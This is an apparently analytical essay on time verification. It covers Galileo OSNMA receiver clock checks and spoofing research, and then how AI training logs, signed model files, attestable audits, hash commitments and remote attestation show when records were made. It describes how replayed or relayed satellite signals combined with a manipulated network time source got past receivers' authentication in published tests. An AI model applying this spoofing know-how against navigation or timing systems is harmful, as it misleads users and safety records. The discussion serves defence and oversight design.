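Suppose the receiver's clock is 4 seconds slow and each message takes a tenth of a second. The receiver sends its request when its clock reads 12:00:00.0. The server receives the request at 12:00:04.1 and answers at once, and the reply arrives when the receiver's clock reads 12:00:00.2. The clock must therefore be between 3.9 and 4.1 seconds slow.

If someone delays the request by 12 seconds, the server receives it at 12:00:16.1, and the receiver can conclude only that its clock is between 3.9 and 16.1 seconds slow. Because the clock might be more than 15 seconds slow, the receiver must treat it as unsafe, even though it is fine. If someone delays the reply by 12 seconds instead, the receiver can conclude only that its clock is somewhere between 4.1 seconds slow and 8.1 seconds fast. The usual method of taking the midpoint would wrongly show the clock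 as 2 seconds fast, but the 4.1-second limit on how slow it can be is still correct.

An adversary can't make an unsafe clock look safe by delaying messages. If the receiver's clock is more than 15 seconds slow, the server's time is already more than 15 seconds ahead of *τ_1* when the request leaves, and delaying the request only widens the gap. Bringing the gap below 15 seconds would require delivering the request before the receiver sent it, which is impossible. Delaying the reply affects only the limit on how fast the clock could be, so the receiver still detects that its clock is slow.

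When the receiver corrects its clock, the whole range of possible offsets must end up within 15 seconds of zero. If the messages spent more than 30 seconds in transit, no correction can achieve this, and the receiver must leave the clock unchanged and stop authenticating. After a successful exchange, the receiver adds the drift it expects to work out when the clock will next need checking.

An adversary who controls the network can still block the exchange. The receiver must then either stop using OSNMA when its clock is due for a check or continue without the guarantee. Anderson and colleagues conclude that provable safety requires the receiver to stop. They expect resistance to this rule where a busy time server would delay flights or taxi rides.

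### How long a clock stays within the limits

Between calibrations, *B* must grow with the clock's possible drift. Ardizzon, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Crystal Oscillators in OSNMA-Enabled Receivers*, calculated how long various clocks can run before their error exceeds the limits of 15 and 165 seconds. They used worst-case figures from manufacturers' datasheets and did not measure any clocks.

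Most receivers keep time with a quartz crystal. A plain one costs a few euros and can be wrong by more than ten parts per million. A temperature-compensated crystal corrects for temperature and is accurate to about one part per million at a similar price. A crystal in a small oven reaches about a tenth of a part per million, but it uses over a watt and costs much more. The study covers 15 temperature-compensated models and several low-power clocks of the kind that keep time in a portable device while its main clock is off.

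| Type of clock | Time until *B* reaches 15 seconds | Time until *B* reaches 165 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature-compensated crystal | 29 to 174 days | 0.9 to 3.6 years |
| Low-power clock | 3 to 12 days | 35 to 127 days |

Ten of the 15 temperature-compensated models have the same figures, half a part per million for temperature and one part per million for the first year's ageing. Together these allow an error of about 0.13 seconds a day, so a clock could be off by 15 seconds after 116 days. The allowance for ageing increases after the first year, and the accumulated error could reach 110 seconds after two years.

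Ardizzon and colleagues chose two years because they expect a smart tachograph to go that long between workshop visits, when a technician can reset its clock. Twelve of the 15 models keep their error below 165 seconds for that long, but none keeps it below 15 seconds. A tachograph with one of the common models and no other source of time would therefore have to switch to slow tags about four months after each visit.

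The calculation adds the worst effect of temperature to the worst effect of ageing for the whole period, so most clocks should do better. But it assumes that the workshop sets the clock's rate almost perfectly, whereas a crystal straight from the factory is typically off by one or two parts per million. An extra error of one part per million would reduce the 116 days to about 69. The figures for the better crystals also assume that the clock never loses power, because switching it off and on introduces errors that are hard to predict.

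## What happens when the receiver's clock has been changed?

Drift makes a clock wrong slowly, but someone with access to the clock, or to the server that sets it, can make it wrong by any amount at once. The receiver's limit *B* then no longer describes its clock, but the receiver goes on comparing the clock with the signal as before. Suppose *T_L* is 30 seconds, *B* is 10 seconds, the signal is 30 seconds late and the clock is 35 seconds slow:

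*t_loc* − *t_sig* = (*t_true* − 35) − (*t_true* − 30) = −5 seconds

The two times differ by only 5 seconds, so the signal passes both the synchronisation check and the replay check. But the keys for its tags are already public, so anyone could have forged its data.

### Consistent time and correct time

This subtraction cancels any error that the clock and the signal share. If both were another hour or another year behind, the difference would still be 5 seconds. The check can therefore establish only that the two times agree to within a few seconds, not that either is close to the true time. The receiver relies entirely on its clock for that.

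Galileo's official test material uses this property. The European Union publishes hour-long files of satellite messages from October 2023 so that developers can test how their receivers handle key replacement and revocation. Under its receiver guidelines, developers set the receiver's clock to the date and time of each file. A receiver set this way should authenticate messages from 2023, which is what the developer wants in a laboratory, but the receiver cannot detect whether it is in one.

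Ordinary drift could hardly ever produce such a large error. The most common crystals in the study by Ardizzon and colleagues may lose about 0.13 seconds a day, so one would take more than 3,600 years to fall two days behind. A slow crystal can cause a receiver to accept signals that are slightly too late. Signals from last week can pass only if a person or a fault has set the clock back to last week, and a value of *B* calculated from drift does not account for such a change.

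### Tests on real receivers

Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested how receivers behave when their clocks have been changed. The first version of their paper, *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (January 2025), extended a 2023 conference paper and covered a commercial Septentrio receiver and another built from open-source software. The 2026 revision, retitled *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, covers two commercial and two software receivers.

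The Septentrio receiver took its reference time from a network server, so anyone able to interfere with that connection could change its clock. Wang and colleagues replayed genuine Galileo signals with various delays. In some tests they left the clock correct, and in others they made it wrong by about the same amount as the signal's delay.

| Version of the paper | Delay of the signal | Receiver's clock | Result |
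|---|---|---|---|
| First | 29.5 seconds | Correct | Accepted |
| First | 30.5 seconds | Correct | Refused |
| First | 32 seconds | Correct | Refused |
| First | 32 seconds | Slow by about the same amount | Accepted, with a displayed difference of 0.771 seconds |
| Revision | About 150 seconds | Slow by about the same amount | Accepted, with a displayed difference of 0.061 seconds |
| Revision | More than two days | Slow by about the same amount | Accepted |

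The check worked when the clock was correct. Receivers rejected replays more than 30 seconds late, and the results at 29.5 and 30.5 seconds put the Septentrio receiver's limit almost exactly at *T_L*. Wang and colleagues infer that this receiver only tests whether *t_loc* − *t_sig* is less than *T_L*, without allowing for *B*. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues had rejected this simpler rule in 2020 as "an over-simplification" for any clock with an uncertain error. The rule is safe if the clock is exact, because a key is still secret 29.5 seconds after its tag. But a receiver whose clock was known to be correct to within a second could also have applied the replay check, which would have detected that a signal 29.5 seconds late was abnormal.

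The replays passed when the receiver's clock was wrong. The displayed difference of 0.061 seconds is smaller than the drift a properly working crystal might show after half a day, so a user who saw it would have had good reason to feel reassured. To measure the real delay in the first version's test, Wang and colleagues had to use a third clock, the public time service of the US standards agency NIST.

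The length of the delay affects what else an attacker could do. After 150 seconds, the keys for ordinary tags are public, but the keys for slow tags are not, because they are released at least 330 seconds after the tag. A receiver that relied only on slow tags would still have had genuine data but been wrong about the time. After two days, both kinds of key are public.

Receivers also accepted forged data, but only for times that had already passed. A forger has only the keys that Galileo has already disclosed, so setting a receiver's clock forward does not help the forger.

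The forgery test in the first version is weaker evidence than the replays. The Septentrio receiver could not pick up the artificial signals, so Wang and colleagues used the software receiver, which could not fetch the time from a network. Altered data failed with the original tags but passed with new tags made from an old key. This confirms what TESLA's design implies about disclosed keys, but the test did not include the clock check.

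### What an attacker needs

An attacker must be able to influence the receiver's source of time and, with the equipment that Wang and colleagues tested, must transmit from within a few metres. According to the first version, the receiver must also be starting up. A receiver already following genuine signals gets Galileo's current time from them, so a large change to its clock would make the two times disagree, and old keys would not fit the sequence it was checking.

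These conditions make it hard for a stranger to mislead many receivers at once, since each receiver's clock has to match the replayed signal. They are a much smaller obstacle to someone who owns or operates the receiver. For example, a driver who wants a false record is already within a few metres of the tachograph, and whether they can change its time depends on how well the manufacturer protected the clock.

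### A flaw in OSNMA or in the receiver?

The first version of the paper describes time manipulation as one of "two critical vulnerabilities" in OSNMA. The other is that a receiver resumes authentication after an interruption without an extra check. The revision presents the clock problem as a condition on the receiver's side.

Earlier work supports the revision. In 2020 Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues warned that late disclosure of keys is vulnerable if someone can make a receiver's clock lag far enough behind. Their analysis, like the later proof by Anderson and colleagues, assumes the clock is within its limit. Wang and colleagues put the clock outside that limit, so their results don't contradict the analysis or the proof.

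The official guidelines also required a sound clock a year before the first version appeared. Under them, manufacturers must consider the security of their time source and the risks of using it. For receivers with a network connection, the guidelines suggest a secure source, such as "a secured implementation of the Network Time Protocol". A receiver that accepts unprotected network time falls short of this.

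The first version's alarm still has some merit. The guidelines make the receiver, or the system containing it, responsible for the integrity of stored cryptographic material and require it to report any breach, but for the time source, they ask only that the risks be taken into account, and they leave the choice of source open. Since nobody certifies receivers for OSNMA, a buyer can't easily find out which time source a manufacturer chose. The cryptography worked as its designers had proved it would, but a commercial product reported successful authentication when the condition for that proof was false. It is fair to call this a security flaw in the product, and clearer official requirements might have prevented it.

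Wang and colleagues report that they informed the receiver manufacturers Septentrio and u-blox, as well as the Galileo help desk, but their paper includes no replies. The European Union's service definition, published six months after the paper's first version, makes manufacturers responsible for implementation, and its performance targets assume that the receiver follows the guidelines. The European GNSS Service Centre had not replaced those guidelines by April 2026, so the official rule on clocks was unchanged.

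### Protecting the clock

Wang and colleagues propose that receivers use authenticated time, prevent their clocks from jumping backwards, and switch OSNMA off when the time source can't be trusted.

Authenticated time is the most direct defense against the weakness they exploited. A signed two-way exchange with a time server protects a receiver from outsiders on the network. It is less effective against an owner who can open the device and change the clock, so the guidelines also recommend protection against tampering.

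Refusing backward jumps would catch the large changes in these tests. A clock that loses a fraction of a second a day would not ordinarily need to be set back two days, so an instruction to return to 3 June is suspicious if the receiver last recorded 5 June. To apply the rule after a power cut, the receiver must keep the latest time it has recorded in permanent memory.

OSNMA's own keys could help. The guidelines allow a receiver to store a key it has verified, and nobody outside Galileo can know a key before its release. If the receiver holds the key for noon on 5 June, it must be at least noon on 5 June, whatever the clock reads. This evidence is only as recent as the last key received, so if the receiver has been off for a month, someone could still set its clock to any moment in that month.

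A ban on backward jumps would also block a needed correction if a fault or an attacker had put the receiver's clock two days ahead. A ban on large jumps would not stop someone from moving the clock back in many small steps. A better rule would limit the total correction to the drift that could have built up since the last trustworthy setting, and require an independent source for anything more.

The guidelines forbid using OSNMA when a receiver can't meet the time requirement, so switching it off complies with them. The receiver can still calculate positions, provided that it notifies the user that they are based on unauthenticated data. But it can be hard to tell when to switch OSNMA off, because an unprotected network connection may give no sign that someone has altered the time. Switching off therefore works only if the manufacturer treats every unprotected time source as untrustworthy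 from the start. It also lets anyone who can block the trusted source turn authentication off.

The first version of the paper suggested a smaller *T_L* or *B* as a defence against replays to a receiver with a correct clock. This would shorten the delay that a receiver tolerates but cause more false alarms. It would not help against a changed clock, because the replay that was 150 seconds late appeared to differ from the clock by only 0.061 seconds, which any workable limit would allow.

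Other checks don't depend on the OSNMA time rule. The European Union's guidelines suggest that a receiver monitor the strength and direction of the signals, compare its position with readings from an odometer or motion sensors, and compare the time calculated from the satellites with the performance of its internal clock. If someone has altered the network time but not the crystal, the last comparison could expose the change.

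### Relaying live signals

A correct clock does not protect against an attacker who relays genuine signals quickly enough. *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026), a European Space Agency article about an annual interference test, defines this attack, called meaconing, as capturing signals from real satellites and rebroadcasting them nearby so that a receiver shows the wrong time or place.

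Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues built a system that receives live satellite signals and retransmits them in under 24 milliseconds (*Cryptography Is Not Enough*, 2022). It leaves the messages unaltered but changes the relative arrival times of signals from different satellites. Delaying all the signals equally would make only the calculated time wrong, but unequal delays also change the calculated position.

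In tests, the system misled a commercial receiver and a software receiver by up to about 4,000 kilometres. To confirm that the messages were intact, Motallebighomi and colleagues compared 300 bits before and after the relay and found them identical. Neither receiver supported OSNMA. The live tests used GPS because few Galileo satellites were sending authentication data at the time, and a separate Galileo test used simulated signals. The case against OSNMA is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because a genuine message with a genuine tag that arrives long before its key should pass every check that OSNMA makes.

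Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a Septentrio receiver with OSNMA. It accepted relayed signals up to 29.5 seconds late while starting up. When it had already been following genuine signals, it accepted relayed ones up to 1.4 seconds late and rejected them at 1.5 seconds. The limit was lower in this case because a longer delay moved each two-second page of the message out of its place in the sub-frame, so the receiver could no longer read the keys correctly. An internet connection usually adds much less than 1.4 seconds of delay.

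A delay of 24 milliseconds is less than a thousandth of *T_L*. A typical crystal could accumulate that much error in four and a half hours, so a receiver would need frequent and very accurate calibration to set its limit low enough to detect the relay. In a relay, the data is authentic and the time is nearly right, but the position is false. If the clock has been changed and the signal is old, the receiver is wrong about when the data was current, and the data itself may be forged.

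### Galileo's Signal Authentication Service

To counter false ranges, Galileo plans to authenticate the ranging signal as well as the data. Its planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) uses an encrypted signal that the current satellites can broadcast on a different frequency from OSNMA. Someone who doesn't know the encrypted code can't generate the signal in advance with arrival times that suit a false position.

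The first test with satellites in orbit took place on 16 September 2026. According to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026), five satellites broadcast the encrypted signal over Europe for two hours. Receivers at Andøya in Norway and at ESA's navigation laboratory in the Netherlands used it to find their positions. The Norwegian site was hosting Jammertest, where the authorities broadcast jamming and false signals. EUSPA's *Galileo achieves first-ever civil authenticated GNSS position using Signal Authentication Service (SAS)* (2026) calls the result the first civil position authenticated through both navigation data and ranging.

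EUSPA and its partners plan to validate the service in 2027 before declaring it operational. It will be free and available worldwide. For the second generation of satellites, the European Union also plans a service called OS-A, which will authenticate both the data and the signals of Galileo's open service.

Joerg Hahn, ESA's head of Galileo engineering, said that with both forms of authentication users "will know they can trust the position their device is showing". The European Union's service definition, however, states that SAS, like OSNMA, doesn't by itself guarantee an authentic position. ESA expects the combination to detect "a wide range" of spoofing attacks, which is a more modest and better supported claim than Hahn's.

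Encryption doesn't stop someone from recording a signal and rebroadcasting it whole. Motallebighomi and colleagues argue that even secret codes would not fully prevent attacks like theirs, because an attacker can use directional antennas to separate the signals of different satellites without knowing the codes. Narula and Humphreys' proof about one-way signals applies here too.

SAS probably won't remove the need for a reliable clock either. According to the European Union's service definition, SAS will not authenticate in real time, and Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues had already concluded that any satellite service with delayed authentication needs an independent source of time, whether it protects the data or the ranging code. ESA's account of the September test describes receivers under attack from false signals but mentions no trial in which a receiver's clock was wrong.

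## How do AI training and evaluation records show when they were made?

Every Galileo message includes a time that the receiver can compare with its own clock. AI developers, by contrast, sign logs, weight files, build records and test results in several formats, some of which have no field for the time. When a record does include a time, it may come from the developer's own clock, a cloud company's or an outside authority's.

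### Training logs

While a model trains, the training program usually writes a log with the step number, the model's current error and the time on the computer's clock. The developer can sign this log or link its entries in a hash chain, but the developer still supplies the times.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a log that a dishonest developer would find hard to fabricate, even with control of the training script, data, memory and storage. A second program on the same machine keeps a "tape" with a record for every update to the model. Each record contains a hash of the training data for that update, short fingerprints of the model before and after it, the hash of the previous record and a signature. The program also repeats some updates to check them, and it chooses them by hashing what it has just recorded, so the developer can't predict which ones it will repeat.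 For a model with 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and raised memory use by at most 11%. The fast version relies on what Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption, that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate the second program, whose code they have obfuscated.

Each signing key on the tape signs one record, and the program derives the next key by hashing the current one. Someone who stole a key from the tape halfway through a training run could therefore compute only the later keys and could not forge records already on the tape. In Galileo's chain, by contrast, each key reveals the earlier ones.

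The tape's opening record contains a timestamp, a nonce, and hashes of the initial model and the training code, but the records of individual updates contain no time. The program that writes the timestamp runs on the developer's machine, so it presumably uses the developer's clock. To verify a tape, Liu and Sharma compare the opening record with the nonce and the initial model, then check the links, the signatures and the repeated updates, but they do not check the timestamp.

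How the records are delivered provides better evidence. Liu and Sharma run a public leaderboard whose server receives the tape over a live connection during training. If training takes three weeks, the server's own clock can show roughly when each record was made. They chose live streaming because the tape is large, not to date it, and they note that a developer could save the tape on a local disk without changing the verification procedure. A saved tape would pass the same checks, but nobody outside would have seen it being produced.

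### Signed model files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, which an industry group within the Open Source Security Foundation developed. The signer lists every file that belongs to the model with its hash, including files such as the weights, the configuration and sometimes the datasets, and signs the list. Anyone with the public key can check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. The format also has an optional section for annotations, but the announcement mentions no field for the time.

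The packaging around the list may still include a time. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the list is an in-toto statement (in-toto is an open format for signed claims about how software was produced). An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and a Sigstore bundle holds the envelope.

The kind of key determines what the bundle shows about time. If the publisher uses a bare key or a self-signed certificate, nothing in the signature dates it. If the publisher uses Sigstore, a public signing service that issues certificates lasting ten minutes, a verifier must establish that the publisher signed within those ten minutes, and Sigstore relies on a time from another service for this. Two models can therefore both comply with the standard even though only one has an independently dated signature. That date shows only when the publisher signed the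 model, and the weights may be much older.

### Build records

A build record, or provenance, shows how a file was made and from what. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework for such records, requires each record to identify the platform that did the work, but the job's start and finish times are optional. At SLSA's second level and above, the platform's own control software writes the record and the customer's job cannot influence it, so any times in it come from the platform's clock. If the laboratory rents the platform from a cloud company, that clock belongs to an outsider, but a laboratory may also run its own platform.

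A correct finishing time may not show when a file was made, because a job recorded as producing the file could have copied it from its input, as the SLSA documentation acknowledges. The documentation treats this as harmless, because the record is only a claim that the platform produced the file, and a verifier separately checks where the inputs came from. Copying matters more when dating a model, because a job that finished on 3 March may have output weights from the year before. The framework's list of threats also includes forging the timestamp of a change to the source code, which version 1.1 does not address. A separate SLSA record, in which a verifier summarises its checks, has a field for the time of verification, but this field is optional too.

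*AIBoMGen* (2026) applies these formats to training. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and training settings to a platform, which runs the job and returns the trained model with a signed inventory and an in-toto file of hashes. A verifier can upload the inventory to check its format and signature, or upload a dataset or model to check whether its hash matches. The hashes are good evidence of a job's inputs and outputs because the platform records them while the job runs.

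Most developers have nothing this complete. In an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the IETF, Sharif points out that Sigstore signs stored model files but doesn't cover where the training data came from or the answers a model gives later. Sharif adds that no system in production signs each answer so as to tie it to a particular model version and its training data.

### Attestable Audits

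A signature on a test report doesn't show that anyone ran the test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) address this in *Attestable Audits* by running the test in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In their scenario, the developer won't share its model's weights, the auditor won't let the developer see the test questions, and neither trusts the computer running the test.

1. The TEE starts from a known software image and generates a pair of keys. It publishes an attestation that covers the image and the public key.
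2. The developer and the auditor check that the image is one they trust and that the hardware vendor's signature is valid. The developer then encrypts the model for the TEE, and the auditor does the same with the test program and the questions.
3. The TEE decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test program can interfere with the rest of the TEE.
4. The test program outputs one overall result, *R*.
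5. The TEE hashes the model, the test program and the questions, and produces a final attestation that binds these hashes to *R*. It publishes the result and the attestation in a transparency log, then shuts down.

Large models may not fit in a TEE, so before the audit the developer can have a TEE quantise the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to make it smaller. That TEE publishes an attestation linking the hashes of the original and the smaller model.

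After the audit, a user can talk to the model through another TEE, which downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The TEE loads the model only if the hash matches. With each answer, it sends an attestation that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and *R*. The user can keep this attestation and show it to a regulator if the model does something the audit should have caught.

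The description of the final attestation is inconsistent. The text states that the attestation binds the result, but in the pseudocode the hardware signs only the hashes of the model and the audit, and the TEE publishes the result, *R*, separately. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would show that the test ran on this model but not what score the model got. This is probably a slip, because the text is clear about the intention.

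Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, the TEEs from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three public tests, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising news articles and responding to toxic messages. They ran the prompts in the enclave, on ordinary processors without an enclave, and on a graphics processor (GPU). The model's weights were reduced to 4 bits each, except on the GPU, where they stayed at 16 bits.

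| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure matches the table, but the second is the ratio of ordinary processors to the GPU. At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because the enclave has no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses GPUs with TEE support to cost as little as five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

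The enclave tested a compressed model, which scored 7.5 percentage points below the GPU version on MMLU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a difference in how much text the model could take in at once. A developer who deploys the full model but audits a compressed version of it can use attestation to prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two would get the same score.

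### When did the audit happen?

The protocol has no field for the time. Schnabl and colleagues say they leave out details that matter in practice, including the prevention of replay. Yet they suggest that, after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the model driving "at a given time" had passed a proper audit. For that, the court would need to know when the model was driving and whether the audit came first.

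The protocol does establish, without relying on clocks, that the audit came before the model's answers. The TEE that serves the model includes the audit's attestation in its own, which it can't do until the audit has produced one, so any answer it signs must be later than the audit. But this gives no dates, and it doesn't show that the audit is the latest. If the log contains a good result from March and a bad one from July for the same model, the protocol doesn't require the TEE to use the July one.

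The prototype's hardware supplies a date that the protocol doesn't require. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, every attestation from a Nitro enclave contains its creation time in milliseconds, while the nonce is optional. The Nitro Hypervisor, AWS's software for running virtual machines, creates the attestation, so the time comes from AWS and not from the developer or the auditor. This is stronger evidence than a date the laboratory wrote itself if the reader trusts AWS, which the rest of the attestation requires anyway.

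A verifier could easily ignore this timestamp. AWS lists three validation steps, which are to decode the document, check the chain of certificates and check the signature. None of them compares the timestamp with the verifier's clock. The verifier does need a clock to check that the current date falls within each certificate's period of validity. This rule suits a service that checks an enclave over a live connection, but an archived audit would fail the check once a certificate had expired, even if the audit was genuine. A regulator reading it then would have to check whether the certificates were valid on the date in the document, which means relying on the timestamp.

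A single date may also not be enough for a long test. At 1.84 tokens per second, a million-token test would take more than six days. On AWS, the attestation from the start of the audit would have its own timestamp, but the final attestation in the pseudocode does not refer to it. A developer would have to link the two to show when the test began.

### An evaluation with an outside timestamp

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) builds on Attestable Audits and treats time explicitly. In its design, a public agency uses a language model to help assess grant applications, and a rejected applicant may ask an auditor to check that the agency used the model and scoring rules it declared. A TEE signs a bundle containing the model's assessment, hashes of the application and of everything the model read, a measurement of the software and scoring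 rules, and a timestamp from an outside time-stamping authority. The agency then writes the bundle to an append-only log.

The agency also signs a list of the approved model, scoring rules and prompt when it adopts its policy, and puts the list in a transparency log. Otherwise it could change the rules after the event and claim they had always applied. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

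The outside timestamp improves on the enclave's own, but the design does not specify which hash the authority stamps. If it stamps the hash of the assessment, the assessment must be older than the timestamp. If it stamps only the hash of the application, the agency might have produced the assessment much later. Bicakci wants the auditor to confirm that the timestamp is older than the applicant's complaint, but this is useful only if the authority stamped the assessment or something that depends on it. The TEE signs the bundle with the timestamp already in it, so the timestamp gives the earliest possible date for the signature, and the latest has to come from the log. Bicakci has not built the system, so there are no measurements of its overhead.

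Few customers of commercial models can obtain attestations like these. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google sells TEE machines and an attestation service, but that customers who use Gemini through Vertex AI cannot have it run in a TEE. Customers of Amazon's Bedrock service are in the same position. Bicakci cites a Microsoft Azure service that does run a language model in a TEE and publishes which versions of the model and software it has approved.

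### Published reports and system cards

Most of what the public knows about how AI models perform in safety tests comes from documents that developers publish, often called model cards or system cards. The developer usually puts a date on the first page. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call a model card "a disclosure, not a verifiable credential". A model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one it describes.

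A published card may be easier to date than a signed report that the laboratory has kept private. When a laboratory releases a card with a new model, journalists, researchers and web archives download copies on the same day. The laboratory can't later claim that it published the card earlier, or change the text without someone noticing. These copies show when the card was published, but not when the tests were run. The tests may have used an earlier version of the model, and readers have only the developer's account of their dates.

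### Publishing a hash now and the content later

A developer can publish only a hash and still get the benefit of public copies, without revealing anything confidential. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) gives the example of a company that commits to its training data and later opens the commitment to a regulator. The same method works for weights, test questions and results. An auditor that publishes the hash of a test before seeing a model's answers can later prove that it did not choose the questions to suit those answers.

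A laboratory can reveal the weights behind a hash without enabling anyone to find different weights with the same hash, whereas in TESLA anyone can make valid tags once the key is public. A regulator who first sees the weights ten years later can still check them against the hash, as long as the hash function remains secure.

The match does not show when the laboratory made the commitment, however. A file has the same hash whether the laboratory computes it in March or September. If the laboratory hands over the hash and the file together in September and says that it computed the hash in March, the hash is not evidence for the earlier date. The laboratory needs an outside record of when the hash appeared, such as one kept by a newspaper, a transparency log or the regulator. A public record can convince anyone who trusts the record-keeper, unlike a Galileo receiver's private record of when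 a tag arrived.

A laboratory might also publish several hashes and reveal only the favorable results. Suppose it tests a model five times and commits to each result. Opening one commitment shows that this result is authentic and old, but the reader also needs to know about the other four. It would help to require the laboratory to number its commitments in a public list and open all of them on request. This rule would still not reveal a test that the laboratory never committed to.

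### Snapshots of a model in training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied this idea to agreements between governments on large training runs. Software built into AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory, and an inspector could retrieve it later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights. Governments would also track the supply of chips, so that nobody could train on hardware that inspectors didn't know about. Because the chip takes the snapshot, a developer couldn't invent a more innocent training run after learning what the inspector wants to see.

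*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspectors analysing logs from a sample of chips with proofs of this kind, but says the approach still needs further research and development.

Other researchers have done without the special chips and put the commitments on a blockchain, a public append-only ledger. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist divides a training run into short segments and saves the model's state at the start of each segment and its weights at the end. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), the scientist combines the hashes of that epoch's segments into a single hash and posts it to the ledger. The verifier then picks segments at random, repeats their training steps and measures how far the resulting weights are from the saved ones. If a tenth of the segments were false, checking 20 would find at least one false segment about 88% of the time.

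The scientist must make the commitment before learning which segments the verifier will choose, because otherwise only those segments would have to be genuine. *SciCheck* therefore takes its random numbers from something that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the hash of the ledger's next block. Once the verifier has chosen, the scientist can delete the other segments, so the disk never needs to hold more than one epoch of saved states plus the selected segments.

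*OVIG* (2026) likewise selects the parts to check only after the developer has posted its commitments, but the developer posts them after training ends. The ledger therefore gives a single date by which the whole run existed, while *SciCheck* gives one for each epoch. *OVIG* also assumes that most members of a checking committee are honest and that the developer keeps the underlying evidence available.

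Both schemes put a latest possible date on the training but not an earliest one. A scientist who completed a run last year could post its hashes this year, one epoch at a time and at a believable pace. The repeated segments would match because the training happened. To rule this out, the run would have to contain something from this year that nobody could have predicted last year. The nonce in the opening record of Liu and Sharma's tape could do this if the verifier chooses it, though it would date the tape and not necessarily the first time the developer trained the model.

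### What the law and standards require

Legal rules on AI records require dates but not evidence that the dates are right. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It doesn't list what each entry must contain for most systems, but logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, must include the date and time each use started and ended. The article does not specify whose clock must supply these times, how accurate the clock must be or how to check it.

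Article 12 applies to systems in use, so it does not cover training logs. The Act's annex on technical documentation requires developers of high-risk systems to keep test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. As worded, this requirement does not call for independent evidence of the date, so a laboratory can meet it by writing "3 March" on a report and signing it.

Article 12 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 at the latest for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometrics and recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI system logging intended to provide common requirements and a shared model for the information in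 logs.

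## How does a remote verifier test that an attestation is current?

Unlike a Galileo receiver, which can only receive signals, a verifier on the internet can often send a question to the machine it is checking and time the answer, so their clocks don't need to agree. In their 2023 architecture for the IETF, which sets internet standards, Birkholz and colleagues describe this method and two others, one using timestamps and the other using identifiers that a third party sends out at intervals. They also separate the verifier, which judges the attester's evidence and issues a result, from the relying party, which acts on the result. A regulator could fill both roles or rely on a testing firm as its verifier.

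### Comparing timestamps

In the timestamp method, the attester reads its clock, signs the time together with its claims, and sends everything in one message. The verifier compares the stated time, *t_a*, with the reading of its own clock, *t_v*, and accepts the evidence if it looks recent enough:

*t_v* − *t_a* < threshold

The relying party can test the verifier's result in the same way, and the result may also carry an expiry time. This method is efficient because nobody has to wait for a question, and the parties can store evidence and reuse it until it is too old. But both clocks must be trustworthy and roughly synchronised. The manufacturer can vouch for the attester's clock, but the verifier will usually also need to know how that clock gets its time.

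Suppose the threshold is 10 minutes and the evidence is an hour old. If both clocks are correct, the verifier refuses it. If the verifier's clock is 55 minutes slow, or the attester's clock was 55 minutes fast at signing, the evidence appears to be 5 minutes old and passes. The opposite errors make the verifier refuse good evidence. The formula sets no lower limit on apparent age, so evidence from a clock that is a day fast would pass for about a day. A careful verifier would also refuse timestamps that are further ahead of its own clock than the permitted error.

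Galileo's rule has the same form but treats clock error differently. A Galileo receiver subtracts *B* from its limit, because anyone can forge the data once the key is public. Birkholz and colleagues instead make the threshold large enough to cover the greatest permitted difference between the clocks. If a policy allows evidence to be 5 minutes old and the clocks may differ by a minute, the threshold is 6 minutes, and evidence that is almost 7 minutes old can pass. This is usually reasonable, because an attestation's signature doesn't become forgeable after a few minutes.

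### Sending a nonce

A nonce removes the need for an agreed time, so the test works even if a regulator's clock is two days slow and the clock on a laboratory's machine is a year fast.

1. The regulator generates a random 64-bit nonce and sends it when its own clock reads 14:00:00.
2. The machine signs a statement containing the hash of a model, a test score and the nonce.
3. The answer arrives when the regulator's clock reads 14:00:04.
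4. The regulator checks the signature and confirms that the nonce in the answer is the one it sent.

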